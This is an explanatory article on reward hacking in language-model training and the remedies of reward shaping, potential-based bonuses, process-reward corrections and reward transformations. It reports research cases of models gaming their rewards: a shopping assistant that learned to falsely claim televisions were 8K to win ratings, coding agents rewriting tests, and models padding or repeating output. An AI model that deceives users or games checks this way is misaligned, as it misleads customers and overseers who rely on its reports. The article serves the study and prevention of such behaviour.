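# Reward shaping and constrained optimisation for keeping language models on long-term goals

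## How can a language model earn a high reward and miss the goal?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of writing. They then adjust it to answer questions, write code or give advice the way people want, and much of this adjustment uses reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Nobody knows how to write down "what people want" as a number, so the reward is a stand-in, such as a learned score, a passed test or a user's approval at the end of a chat. A model can therefore earn a high reward while serving people badly. Two families of remedy are reward shaping, which changes the reward before training uses it, and constrained optimisation, which limits how far training may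 go to increase the reward.

A customer asks a shopping assistant for a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see in its product table that none of the shop's three sets is 8K, but the customer can't see the table. The assistant can admit that the shop has no 8K set and lose the sale, or it can exaggerate what the sets offer and sell the wrong television. The customer rates the service at the end of the chat, before any television has arrived. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant like this on such ratings, and it learned to claim that two of the sets were 8K.

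### The model as a policy

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms of reinforcement learning to language models. The model is the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, and an action is the next token. The new state is the old state with that token added to the end, so the only randomness is in how the model samples tokens. An episode runs until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

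The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A language model usually receives no reward until the last token of its answer. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first token of a 500-token answer would get credit for less than 1% of the final reward (0.99⁴⁹⁹ is about 0.007), and a long answer would be penalised for its length. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1, which gives every token full credit for the final reward.

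Leaving rewards undiscounted does little to make a language model far-sighted. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the standard set-up treats a whole response as one action. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the response earns one score, and the response has no influence on which prompt comes next. Giving full weight to every reward within an episode therefore doesn't help a customer whose television arrives a week after the episode ends.

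### Where the reward comes from

The score often comes from a reward model, which is a model trained on human or AI preferences to give a response a number. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Training then fits scores r so that the probability of someone preferring response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A leads by one point, annotators should pick it about 73% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Newer recipes also rely heavily on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward too. This penalty grows as the policy's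 output probabilities move away from those of the reference model, the copy saved before reinforcement learning began.

Three training algorithms come up again and again:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and makes tokens that beat the prediction more likely, with a clipping rule to keep each update small.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it, the algorithm samples a group of answers to one question and takes its baseline from the group's scores.
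- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy on the preference pairs themselves, raising the preferred response against the rejected one. Yang and colleagues class it as a method outside reinforcement learning.

### The intended objective and the proxy reward

The intended objective is what designers or users want, and the proxy reward is the measurable score that training maximises in its place. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how the two diverge for each source of reward. A reward model fitted to human choices reduces many considerations to one number and learns to favour whatever reliably won approval, such as an authoritative tone. An AI judge's blind spots carry over into the reward. A checker that looks only at final answers gives the same score to a sound derivation and a correct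 guess with invented reasoning.

Reward hacking is earning a high proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended objective. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that earned points for items along the course. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. Language models hack rewards by padding their answers, agreeing with whatever the user believes and, as coding agents, sometimes rewriting the tests they are supposed to pass.

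In the television case the gap has numbers. Liang and colleagues score the customer's outcome as 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchase misses the stated requirement, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. With no 8K set in the shop, honesty earns the customer 0 and flattery earns −1, while the ratings run the other way. As PPO training went on, satisfaction climbed and average utility fell until it was negative. On average, the customers would have done better to walk out. (Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, so the finding concerns simulated shoppers.)

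### Measuring over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements of how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before the results get worse. Using human judges would have required an enormous number of ratings, so the experiment replaced them with a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The paper calls this model's score the "gold" reward, meaning only that the experiment treats it as the truth.

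The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Some runs used PPO, mostly with the KL penalty switched off. Others used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without training the policy.

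Gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while proxy reward went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point, they found that these curves fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, α sets how much early optimisation helps, and β sets how quickly that benefit erodes. Setting the slope of R to zero gives the distance d at which the gain peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

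The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it on new results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they remained reliable under more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

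Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score, rather than a levelling off, mainly to the policy producing text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy keeps rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping. Ordinary noise is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but still rises.

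Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward.

More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) reran the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold reward they could reach grew roughly in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. In their theory, the useful KL budget grows like log M, so doubling the budget means roughly squaring the amount of data. For the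 smallest noise-free proxy, √log M and log M fit too similarly to tell apart (they explain 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation), while straight-line growth explains only 57%. They selected or reweighted sampled answers and trained no policies, so the exact law may not carry over to full reinforcement learning.

The curves don't explain the television problem, because they describe only the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates. Gao and colleagues state that their set-up leaves out a further gap, between the judge's labels and what people intend, and they mention labellers who choose options that only appear right. A customer who gives top marks to a false promise is that kind of labeller, and a reward model that predicted the customer's ratings perfectly would reproduce the mistake.

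### Can any proxy be safe?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this question by defining when two reward functions are hackable. They are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that switching from π to π′ raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. The uninteresting cases of unhackability are those where one reward is trivial, meaning that every policy has the same value under it, or where the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order.

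They proved that over all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, there is no other way. Take any environment with finitely many states and actions, and a proxy and a true reward that are both non-trivial. Either the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or some change of policy improves the proxy return and worsens the true one. (The paper's abstract omits the exception for equivalent rewards. The theorem includes it.)

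A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes each action in each state times the reward for doing so. Value is therefore linear in those visit counts under both the training reward and the reward that represents the goal, and each reward has one direction of steepest improvement. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step raises value under one reward and lowers it under the other. That step is possible because the set of all stochastic policies leaves room for a small step in any direction.

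Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. The proxy gives one point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it, the two rewards are unhackable. The same rewards become hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, is worth 0.5 by either measure, while always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 by the proxy and 1 to the owner. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy but is worth less to the owner.

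Only some restrictions on the policies help. Keeping just the near-optimal policies, or just the nearly deterministic ones, does not help because both sets still have room for small steps in every direction. Skalse and colleagues showed that with a finite set of policies, every true reward has some proxy that is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by adding the condition that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on a single line. The result guarantees that such a proxy exists, but gives no reason to think that a reward model fitted to customer ratings is one. Language models also draw their tokens at random, so a finite list of policies is not a natural description of what training searches through.

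The theorem is somewhat less worrying than it sounds, because the definition counts every reversal, including behaviour that would earn little proxy reward but a high true reward. Training is unlikely to find such behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the unhackability standard "clearly too restrictive". A proxy also counts as hackable if a bad step exists, even if training never takes it. But the theorem does rule out relying on a cleverly simplified reward alone. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must prevent hacking by limiting the available policies or controlling the optimisation, unless they give up on optimising rewards altogether.

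### Three meanings of "short-term"

Critics often call training of this sort short-term, and the word covers three different faults.

A language model can be rewarded before anyone knows the consequences of its answers. A customer who rates a chat about a new television is rating a prediction of how well it will suit them, and Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant has already influenced that prediction. The assistant earns a higher reward for making the customer too hopeful than for making them rightly disappointed, even if the training algorithm gives more weight to later rewards. Hindsight feedback addresses this problem by collecting the rating after the evaluator has seen real or simulated consequences.

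Training can also ignore later steps. The optimisation horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards count towards an action's score. Suppose the shop kept a month of chats with each customer. If training credits each reply only with its own score, a complaint in week three about a false claim in week one never counts against that claim. A short horizon can be deliberate, though. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that optimises only immediate reward but adds to it an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves later prospects. This method would not reward a shopping assistant for inventing a requirement in its first message so that it could sell a product to meet it in the fourth, unless the overseer approved of the first message.

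Some gains made early in training reverse later in the same run. Gao and colleagues plotted this rise and fall. Halfway through a run, the policy is better than it was at the start, but by the end it may be worse. Stopping early is a reasonable solution if someone is measuring progress towards the actual goal rather than just the reward.

The television experiment shows why it is useful to distinguish between these. Utility declined steadily, with no early peak, so by that measure it would have been best not to train at all. A horizon that covered the whole conversation would not have helped either, because the rating would still have come before the delivery. Even a well-informed rating given a month later is a proxy, which a reward model can learn badly and a policy can over-optimise.

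### What developers can change

Some remedies require a rough estimate of the value beyond which increasing a proxy reward lowers measured quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this value the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They keep rewards near it with Lagrange multipliers, weights that rise while the policy violates a constraint and fall while it meets one.

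| Remedy | What changes | In the shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Adding rewards | Extra terms join the proxy reward | A bonus for checking the product table before answering |
| Transforming rewards | A formula caps or bends the score before training uses it | A perfect rating counts for little more than a good one |
| Limiting drift | A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from the reference model | Sales talk that the original model would rarely produce costs reward |
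| Imposing constraints | An expected quantity must stay above or below a threshold | Ratings may rise only while false product claims stay below 1% |
| Changing the timing of feedback | The evaluator sees real or simulated consequences first | The customer rates the chat after the television arrives |

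## When can extra rewards be added without changing the goal?

Rewards that arrive only at the end of an answer are hard to learn from. A model that attempts a long proof and fails earns 0 whether it went wrong on the first line or the last. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward, so training can't favour the better ones. Extra rewards for progress along the way can separate these attempts, but a model can then learn to collect those rewards without ever finishing the proof.

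Klassen (2016) describes an early case in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, gaining reward on part of each circle and losing none on the rest. If the penalty for riding away had equalled the reward for riding back, the total reward for each circle would have been zero.

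### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe in general. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising that state is. Whenever an action leads from state s to state s′, add this bonus to the reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, however poor the guesses are. Adding bonuses of this form is called potential-based shaping.

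The proof adds up the bonuses over an episode. Suppose the episode passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The bonuses, discounted like any other reward, come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. The sum collapses like a telescope, leaving only its two ends:

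γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The policy cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the episode starts in s₀ before the policy acts. In a task that goes on forever, the other term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. But a language model's answer ends, so the term depends on where the policy stopped. The standard remedy is to give every terminal state a potential of zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits this condition to later work by Grześ and warns that a learned potential will not satisfy it unless the designer imposes it.

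Under that condition, shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so it preserves the ranking of all policies. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards made an exception for two rewards that rank all policies identically, and potential-based shaping is one way to produce such pairs. The starting potential differs between prompts, but this doesn't change the ranking because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives.

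Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma stresses this condition because people sometimes read the result as a ban on all other bonuses. With language models, the designer does know more, because an action just appends text to the existing text.

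The theorem allows any potential, but some are far more useful than others. The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would get from each state, because a learner would then need to look only one step ahead. Klassen describes a grid puzzle in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes the intended way with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is a good estimate of the number of steps left, so the potential is minus that number. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can cut learning time substantially.

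### A worked example

In a reasoning task with γ = 1, suppose a correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a designer adds 0.3 for every plausible step. A correct answer with two plausible steps scores 1.6, but a wrong answer with six scores 1.8, so training favours the wrong answer.

The scheme can be repaired by making the potential equal to 0.3 times the number of plausible steps so far, and zero once the answer is finished. Each plausible step still earns 0.3 when the model writes it, but finishing the answer returns the potential to zero, which subtracts everything the steps have earned.

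| | Correct, two steps | Wrong, six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1 | 0 |
| Step bonuses | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total with plain bonuses | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Charge on finishing | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Total with potential-based bonuses | 1 | 0 |

In a language model, each state contains the whole text so far, so there is only one way to reach it. Any step bonus can therefore be written as a rise in a running total, and with γ = 1 that running total is a potential. The two schemes differ only in the final deduction, which returns the potential to zero and which the plain scheme omits.

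### How models exploit process rewards

The 0.3 in the example is a process reward, a reward for an intermediate step. Process rewards often come from a process reward model, which scores a chain of reasoning line by line. The scores reflect whether each step looks right, and every step can look right even when the final answer is wrong.

This happens in real training. *VeriGate* (2026) includes an answer from a policy trained on process scores instead of a final-answer check. The answer was laid out in neat steps and scored highly, but it contained a basic reasoning error and reached the wrong result.

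*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the problem develops during training. The researchers were training a model to write critiques of answers and then judge the answers, with a process reward for critiques that resembled those written by people. They first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human points that the model's critiques covered. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse. A measure that balanced coverage against precision worked for longer. Late in training, though, the model began repeating identical critiques, its responses became extremely long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then had the system that compared critiques check for repetition first, which closed that loophole but left the model with an incentive to find others.

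Adding up step scores gives longer answers more chances to collect reward. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes work that identified summation as a primary cause of this kind of hacking, and that reduced it substantially by replacing the sum of future rewards with their minimum. Adding plausible steps can't raise the minimum. In the worked example, if the final answer's reward counts as one of the steps, the minimum is 0.3 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one.

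### Two corrections for process rewards

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) still add up the rewards but correct the bonuses. They first measured how often a process reward would favour the wrong answer. They used VersaPRM, a collection of about 84,000 reasoning trajectories for 5,750 questions, or roughly 15 per question. Each line in a trajectory is labelled 1 for good or −1 for poor, and each trajectory is marked correct or incorrect. For each question, they added each trajectory's line labels to its final result and looked for the highest-scoring trajectory.

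A correct final answer adds 1 to the total, the same as one good line, so a wrong answer with ten good lines scores 10 and a correct answer with three good lines scores 4. The table gives shares of all trajectories. "Top" means no other answer to the same question scored higher.

| Reward | Correct and top | Correct but outscored | Wrong but top | Wrong and outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
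| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |

Under the original reward, about six in seven correct answers scored lower than some other answer. That figure overstates the danger, since it includes short correct answers that scored lower than longer correct ones. The 3.2% is a better measure, and represents about 2,700 wrong answers with the top score for their question. Delta, an earlier correction, stopped nearly all the correct answers from being outscored but left more wrong ones with the top score.

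Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts the average bonus in an answer from each step's bonus, so the corrected bonuses always add up to zero. For example, four lines labelled 1, 1, −1 and 1 have an average of 0.5, and the corrected bonuses are 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5. The bad line still gets the lowest bonus, but the bonuses add nothing to the answer's total reward.

Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) changes a bonus only when it would otherwise upset the ranking of correct answers above wrong ones. Let U be the largest process reward available from a given state, or zero if that is negative. For a correct answer, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary so that the process reward from that state onward reaches U, which gives a total of 1 + U when the reward of 1 for the correct result is added. For a wrong answer, it cuts the bonus only if the total would otherwise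 exceed 1 + U − ε, where ε is a small positive number. Every correct answer therefore scores higher than every wrong one.

The zeros in the table show that the corrections work on real labels as the algebra implies. They are not evidence about trained models, because Forbes and colleagues analysed incentives in a labelled dataset and reported no training runs. U is also easy to find in a fixed dataset, where all the answers are available to compare. During training, it would have to be found using only the answers the policy had produced so far.

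### Where practical training departs from the theorem

The theorem concerns the total returns of policies, but training algorithms use estimates of how much credit each token deserves. GRPO in its usual form gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on how the answer's total reward compares with the group average. Exact potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every answer's total, so subtracting the average removes it and the shaping has no effect.

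An algorithm can benefit from the extra rewards only if it credits steps separately, for example by giving each step only the rewards that come after it. Potential-based shaping is also safe with such algorithms. From any state s, it lowers the return of every possible continuation by Φ(s), so their order stays the same. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that it also preserves the advantage function, which is the gap in value between an action and the best one.

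The simple version of GRM doesn't have this property. For example, two answers could share their first two lines, labelled 1 and −1. One continues with a single line labelled −1 and gets the right result, while the other continues with eight lines labelled 1 and gets the wrong result. The corrected totals are 1 and 0, as they should be. But from the third line onward, the right answer earns about 0.33 and the wrong one earns 1.6, because the eight lines labelled 1 raised the average and part of the resulting deduction fell on the two shared lines. An algorithm that credits each step with later rewards would therefore push the model towards the wrong continuation. The original GRM had a condition that, in Bahrpeyma's account, stops later bonuses from changing the correction to earlier steps. Forbes and colleagues dropped one such condition to get their simpler formula.

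Two studies that trained models acknowledge that their methods fit the theorem only loosely. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or zoom in on them. The researchers prompted the model for a quick answer before the code ran and again after it had reasoned about the result. A checker scored each answer 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, and the bonus was the second score minus the first. Writing down the answer early raises both scores equally, so it does not increase the bonus.

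A comparison version rewarded the sum of the two scores. Its training accuracy rose fastest at first, then stalled and finished below that of plain GRPO. It averaged 67.5% across five benchmarks, against 72.0% for the version that rewarded the difference. This is good evidence that rewarding a change in score is harder to exploit than rewarding the score's level, at least for this type of task.

It isn't evidence that the optimum stayed the same, and Feng and colleagues call their use of the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". They give two reasons. First, the quick answer is only an approximate measure of a state's value. The theorem allows any potential, so it would still hold, but the bonus becomes a less reliable guide. Second, they normalise the bonus across a group of answers and apply it to each answer as a whole, so its size depends on the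 other answers the model produced. A potential has to depend on the state alone.

Full shaping would also reward the rise in score before the code runs and take back all the bonuses at the end. With only the middle reward, a model that withholds the right answer until after the crop earns a larger bonus than one that had it from the start. Feng and colleagues give the bonus signal a weight of 0.15, against 1 for the final-answer signal, which limits the gain from withholding.

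Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, had a much better way to judge individual steps, because Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can locate the first step that fails. Every step in a complete proof scored 1. In a failed proof, the steps before the first error scored −0.05, and those from the error onward scored −0.1. The ideal potential would be the probability of completing the proof from its current state, but Kim and Yun did not know or estimate it.

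Kim and Yun show that the scores in any one proof can be written as differences in a potential, by starting from zero at the end and working backwards. But this produces a separate potential for each attempt. In the worked example, the starting state would have a potential of −0.6 in the two-step answer and −1.8 in the six-step answer. The theorem requires one number per state, because its proof depends on Φ(s₀) being the same for every policy. Kim and Yun say that they claim no formal guarantee of optimality and use the theorem only as a way to think about their rewards.

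Their scheme has a simpler protection. No step in a failed proof ever earns a positive score, so the model can't earn a reward by padding a failed proof with valid steps. With 64 attempts per problem, their model solved 59.2% of the MiniF2F benchmark, compared with 57.9% for GRPO trained on outcomes alone. On another benchmark, ProofNet, both solved 19%. Even a perfect check on whether steps are valid is only a proxy for whether they help complete the proof. Kim and Yun describe an attempt at a 2019 olympiad problem in which the model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation and then called an automatic solver that couldn't handle the problem. Lean accepted the substitutions, so only the last step received the heavier penalty.

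### What shaping still changes

Shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged can still affect how quickly training finds them. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates already include the potential. The result covers learners that keep a separate estimate for every state and action. A good potential gives these learners better starting estimates, and they can correct a bad one through experience.

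In the ideal theory, adding the same constant to every potential changes nothing. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that this can still make shaping work better in a finite run, because how well a learner uses the bonuses depends on its initial estimates and on the size of the original rewards.

The deduction at the end of an episode can also cause trouble. In the worked example, a correct answer with six plausible steps would earn 1 for being right and lose 1.8 for finishing, so its last action would score −0.8. The optimal policy still finishes because the earlier bonuses made up for this loss, but a half-trained policy may learn to put off finishing. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) avoid this in simulated robot tasks by using a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to keep the potential below 0.9 when reaching the goal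 is worth 1. They use a small, error-prone model to judge which of two images is closer to the goal. They reason that mistakes in a potential slow learning, whereas mistakes in a reward can change what the robot learns to do.

Finite training also affects which policy is learned. Many policies may tie for best. If the reward checks only final answers, a policy that reasons carefully and one that reaches the same answers through invented reasoning score equally well, and the theorem preserves the tie. Shaping can make training more likely to produce one of them. Training may also stop well short of any optimum, in which case a guarantee about optimal policies is of little use.

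Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested extra rewards in small grid games. In one game, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. With only the final reward, which was the correct objective, it succeeded 2.3% of the time. After a language model wrote extra rewards and revised them following short trial runs, success rose to 97.6%. These bonuses were not potential-based, so they were not guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged. In another game, where the agent had to get past lava, the language model's first set of bonuses lowered average success from 64.4% to 38.2%, though results varied widely between runs. A designer who accepts only guaranteed bonuses may miss gains like the one in the key game, but other bonuses have to be tested using the original task's success rate, not the shaped reward.

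### A flawed reward stays flawed

The theorem shows that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy under the designer's reward. If that reward is highest for the wrong behaviour, the wrong behaviour stays optimal, and shaping may help training reach it sooner. Suppose the shopping assistant gets a potential-based bonus for checking the product table before it answers. It receives the bonus when it checks and loses it when the chat ends. The customer still gives a higher rating if the assistant invents an 8K television, so inventing one is still the best policy.

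Often there is no sound reward to preserve. Bahrpeyma distinguishes adding a bonus to a task reward from replacing the task reward with a learned one. When a reward model is the only source of reward, the theorem preserves that model's ranking of policies, including its errors.

Correcting a bad objective therefore requires a bonus or penalty that changes the optimum. A penalty for false product claims has to leave the assistant with less total reward by the end of the chat, which a potential-based term can never do. An overseer's approval must also change the optimum if it is meant to change which actions training favours. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) counts the use of monitors to flag bad behaviour during training as reward shaping, and cautions that shaping "is not a panacea" because nobody can specify a reward perfectly. Yang and colleagues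 add that each extra term gives the policy something new to exploit. For instance, if a monitor misses some false claims, the assistant can make those claims without penalty.

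## Does capping or bending the reward prevent over-optimisation?

A developer who can't repair a reward model can still apply a formula to its scores before they reach the training algorithm. Over-optimisation sets in when the proxy reward is already high and training keeps pushing it higher. If the formula gave a score of 20 no more reward than a score of 5, training would not favour answers that score 20 over answers that score 5.

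### Straight lines, ceilings and curves

Let r be the score that the reward model gives an answer. The simplest cap is a fixed ceiling, such as min(r, 5). Other common formulas depend on the scores from training so far:

- Clipping cuts r off at one standard deviation above or below the running average.
- Standardising subtracts the running average and divides by the standard deviation.
- Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the range, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

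None of these three sets a permanent limit on r. As the policy's scores rise, the running average rises too, which raises the clipping limits. A new highest score also raises the top of the min-max scale.

Two newer formulas bend the reward by applying the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), to the difference between the score r of the policy's answer and the score r_ref of a reference answer. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use log σ(r − r_ref). Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use σ(r − r_ref) and call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). Reward models use the same function to convert a difference in scores into the probability of a preference, so PAR's reward is the reward model's estimate of how likely an annotator is to prefer the policy's answer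 to the reference answer.

The table shows how much reward an answer gains from two extra points, depending on where it starts.

| Change in r − r_ref | Raw score | Ceiling at 5 | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 2 | 2 | 1.984 | 0.016 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.566 | 0.381 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

Under PAR, raising an answer's score from 0 to 2 adds 0.381 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016. The log-sigmoid also flattens for good answers, but it is almost a straight line for bad ones, so it still rewards turning a terrible answer into a poor one. PAR is flat at both ends, so a policy that began with terrible answers would learn slowly from it. However, the policy normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so its scores begin near zero, where PAR is steepest.

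### The ranking survives but the trade-offs change

These formulas never give the lower-scoring of two answers to the same prompt a higher reward, so they preserve the reward model's mistakes along with its good judgements. Suppose the shopping assistant's false promise of an 8K television scores 2 points above the reference answer and the honest reply scores 1 point below it. PAR turns these scores into rewards of 0.88 and 0.27, so the false promise still gets the higher reward.

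Training maximises an average over everything the policy might write, rather than choosing between single answers, so bending the scores can change which policy ranks highest. One policy might always score 2, while another scores 6 half the time and −1 the other half. The erratic policy has the higher raw average, 2.5 against 2. Under PAR it averages 0.63 and the steady one 0.88, so training now pushes towards the steady one. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of whole policies, so it would have kept the erratic one ahead.

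Bending the reward also shifts the balance between prompts, because a two-point gain then counts for far more where the policy is doing badly. With raw scores, the same gain counts equally on every prompt, so training may keep improving answers that are already good. Wang and colleagues consider this shift a benefit separate from preventing hacking, since ordinary training leaves some prompts hardly improved.

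Bending the reward with a sigmoid also makes the reference answer necessary. Since only differences between scores matter, a reward model could score every answer to one prompt ten points higher. Those answers would then all fall on the flat part of the sigmoid, and the language model would learn almost nothing from the prompt. Subtracting the reference answer's score, r_ref, cancels the shift. Fu and colleagues found that a sigmoid without a reference did significantly worse, and that one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

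Finally, the bend changes how far the policy will move for a given gain. When training maximises a reward u minus a KL penalty with weight β, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(u/β). Wang and colleagues set β to 1 and take two answers that annotators would prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. People would see little difference between them if the reference answer is already good. Training on raw scores makes the second answer 10 times likelier relative to the first, while the log-sigmoid makes it 1.01 times likelier. A reward model probably can't tell 99% from 99.9% reliably, so the raw score changes the policy a lot in response to what may be noise.

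### Where the log-sigmoid comes from

Wang and colleagues derived their formula from the goal that the trained model should write answers as the original model would, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, each answer's probability should then be proportional to its original probability times the chance that it is good. Training on a transformed reward u with a KL penalty of weight 1 makes each answer's probability proportional to its original probability times e^u, so u should be the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good. If "good" means better than the reference answer, that chance is σ(r − r_ref), which makes u the log-sigmoid of r − r_ref.

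The choice of reference sets the standard. For helpfulness, the researchers used the original model's 85th-percentile score on each prompt, estimated from 64 samples. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that".

The logarithm also gives a sensible way to combine goals. Adding the logs of two probabilities gives the log of their product, so if the judgements are independent, the sum of two log-sigmoid rewards is the log of the chance that an answer is good in both respects. An answer with a 90% chance of passing on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness has an 81% chance of passing both. An answer with a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other has about a 45% chance of passing both. Adding the raw scores would rate the two answers equally, because the near-certain pass on one goal makes up for the likely failure on the other.

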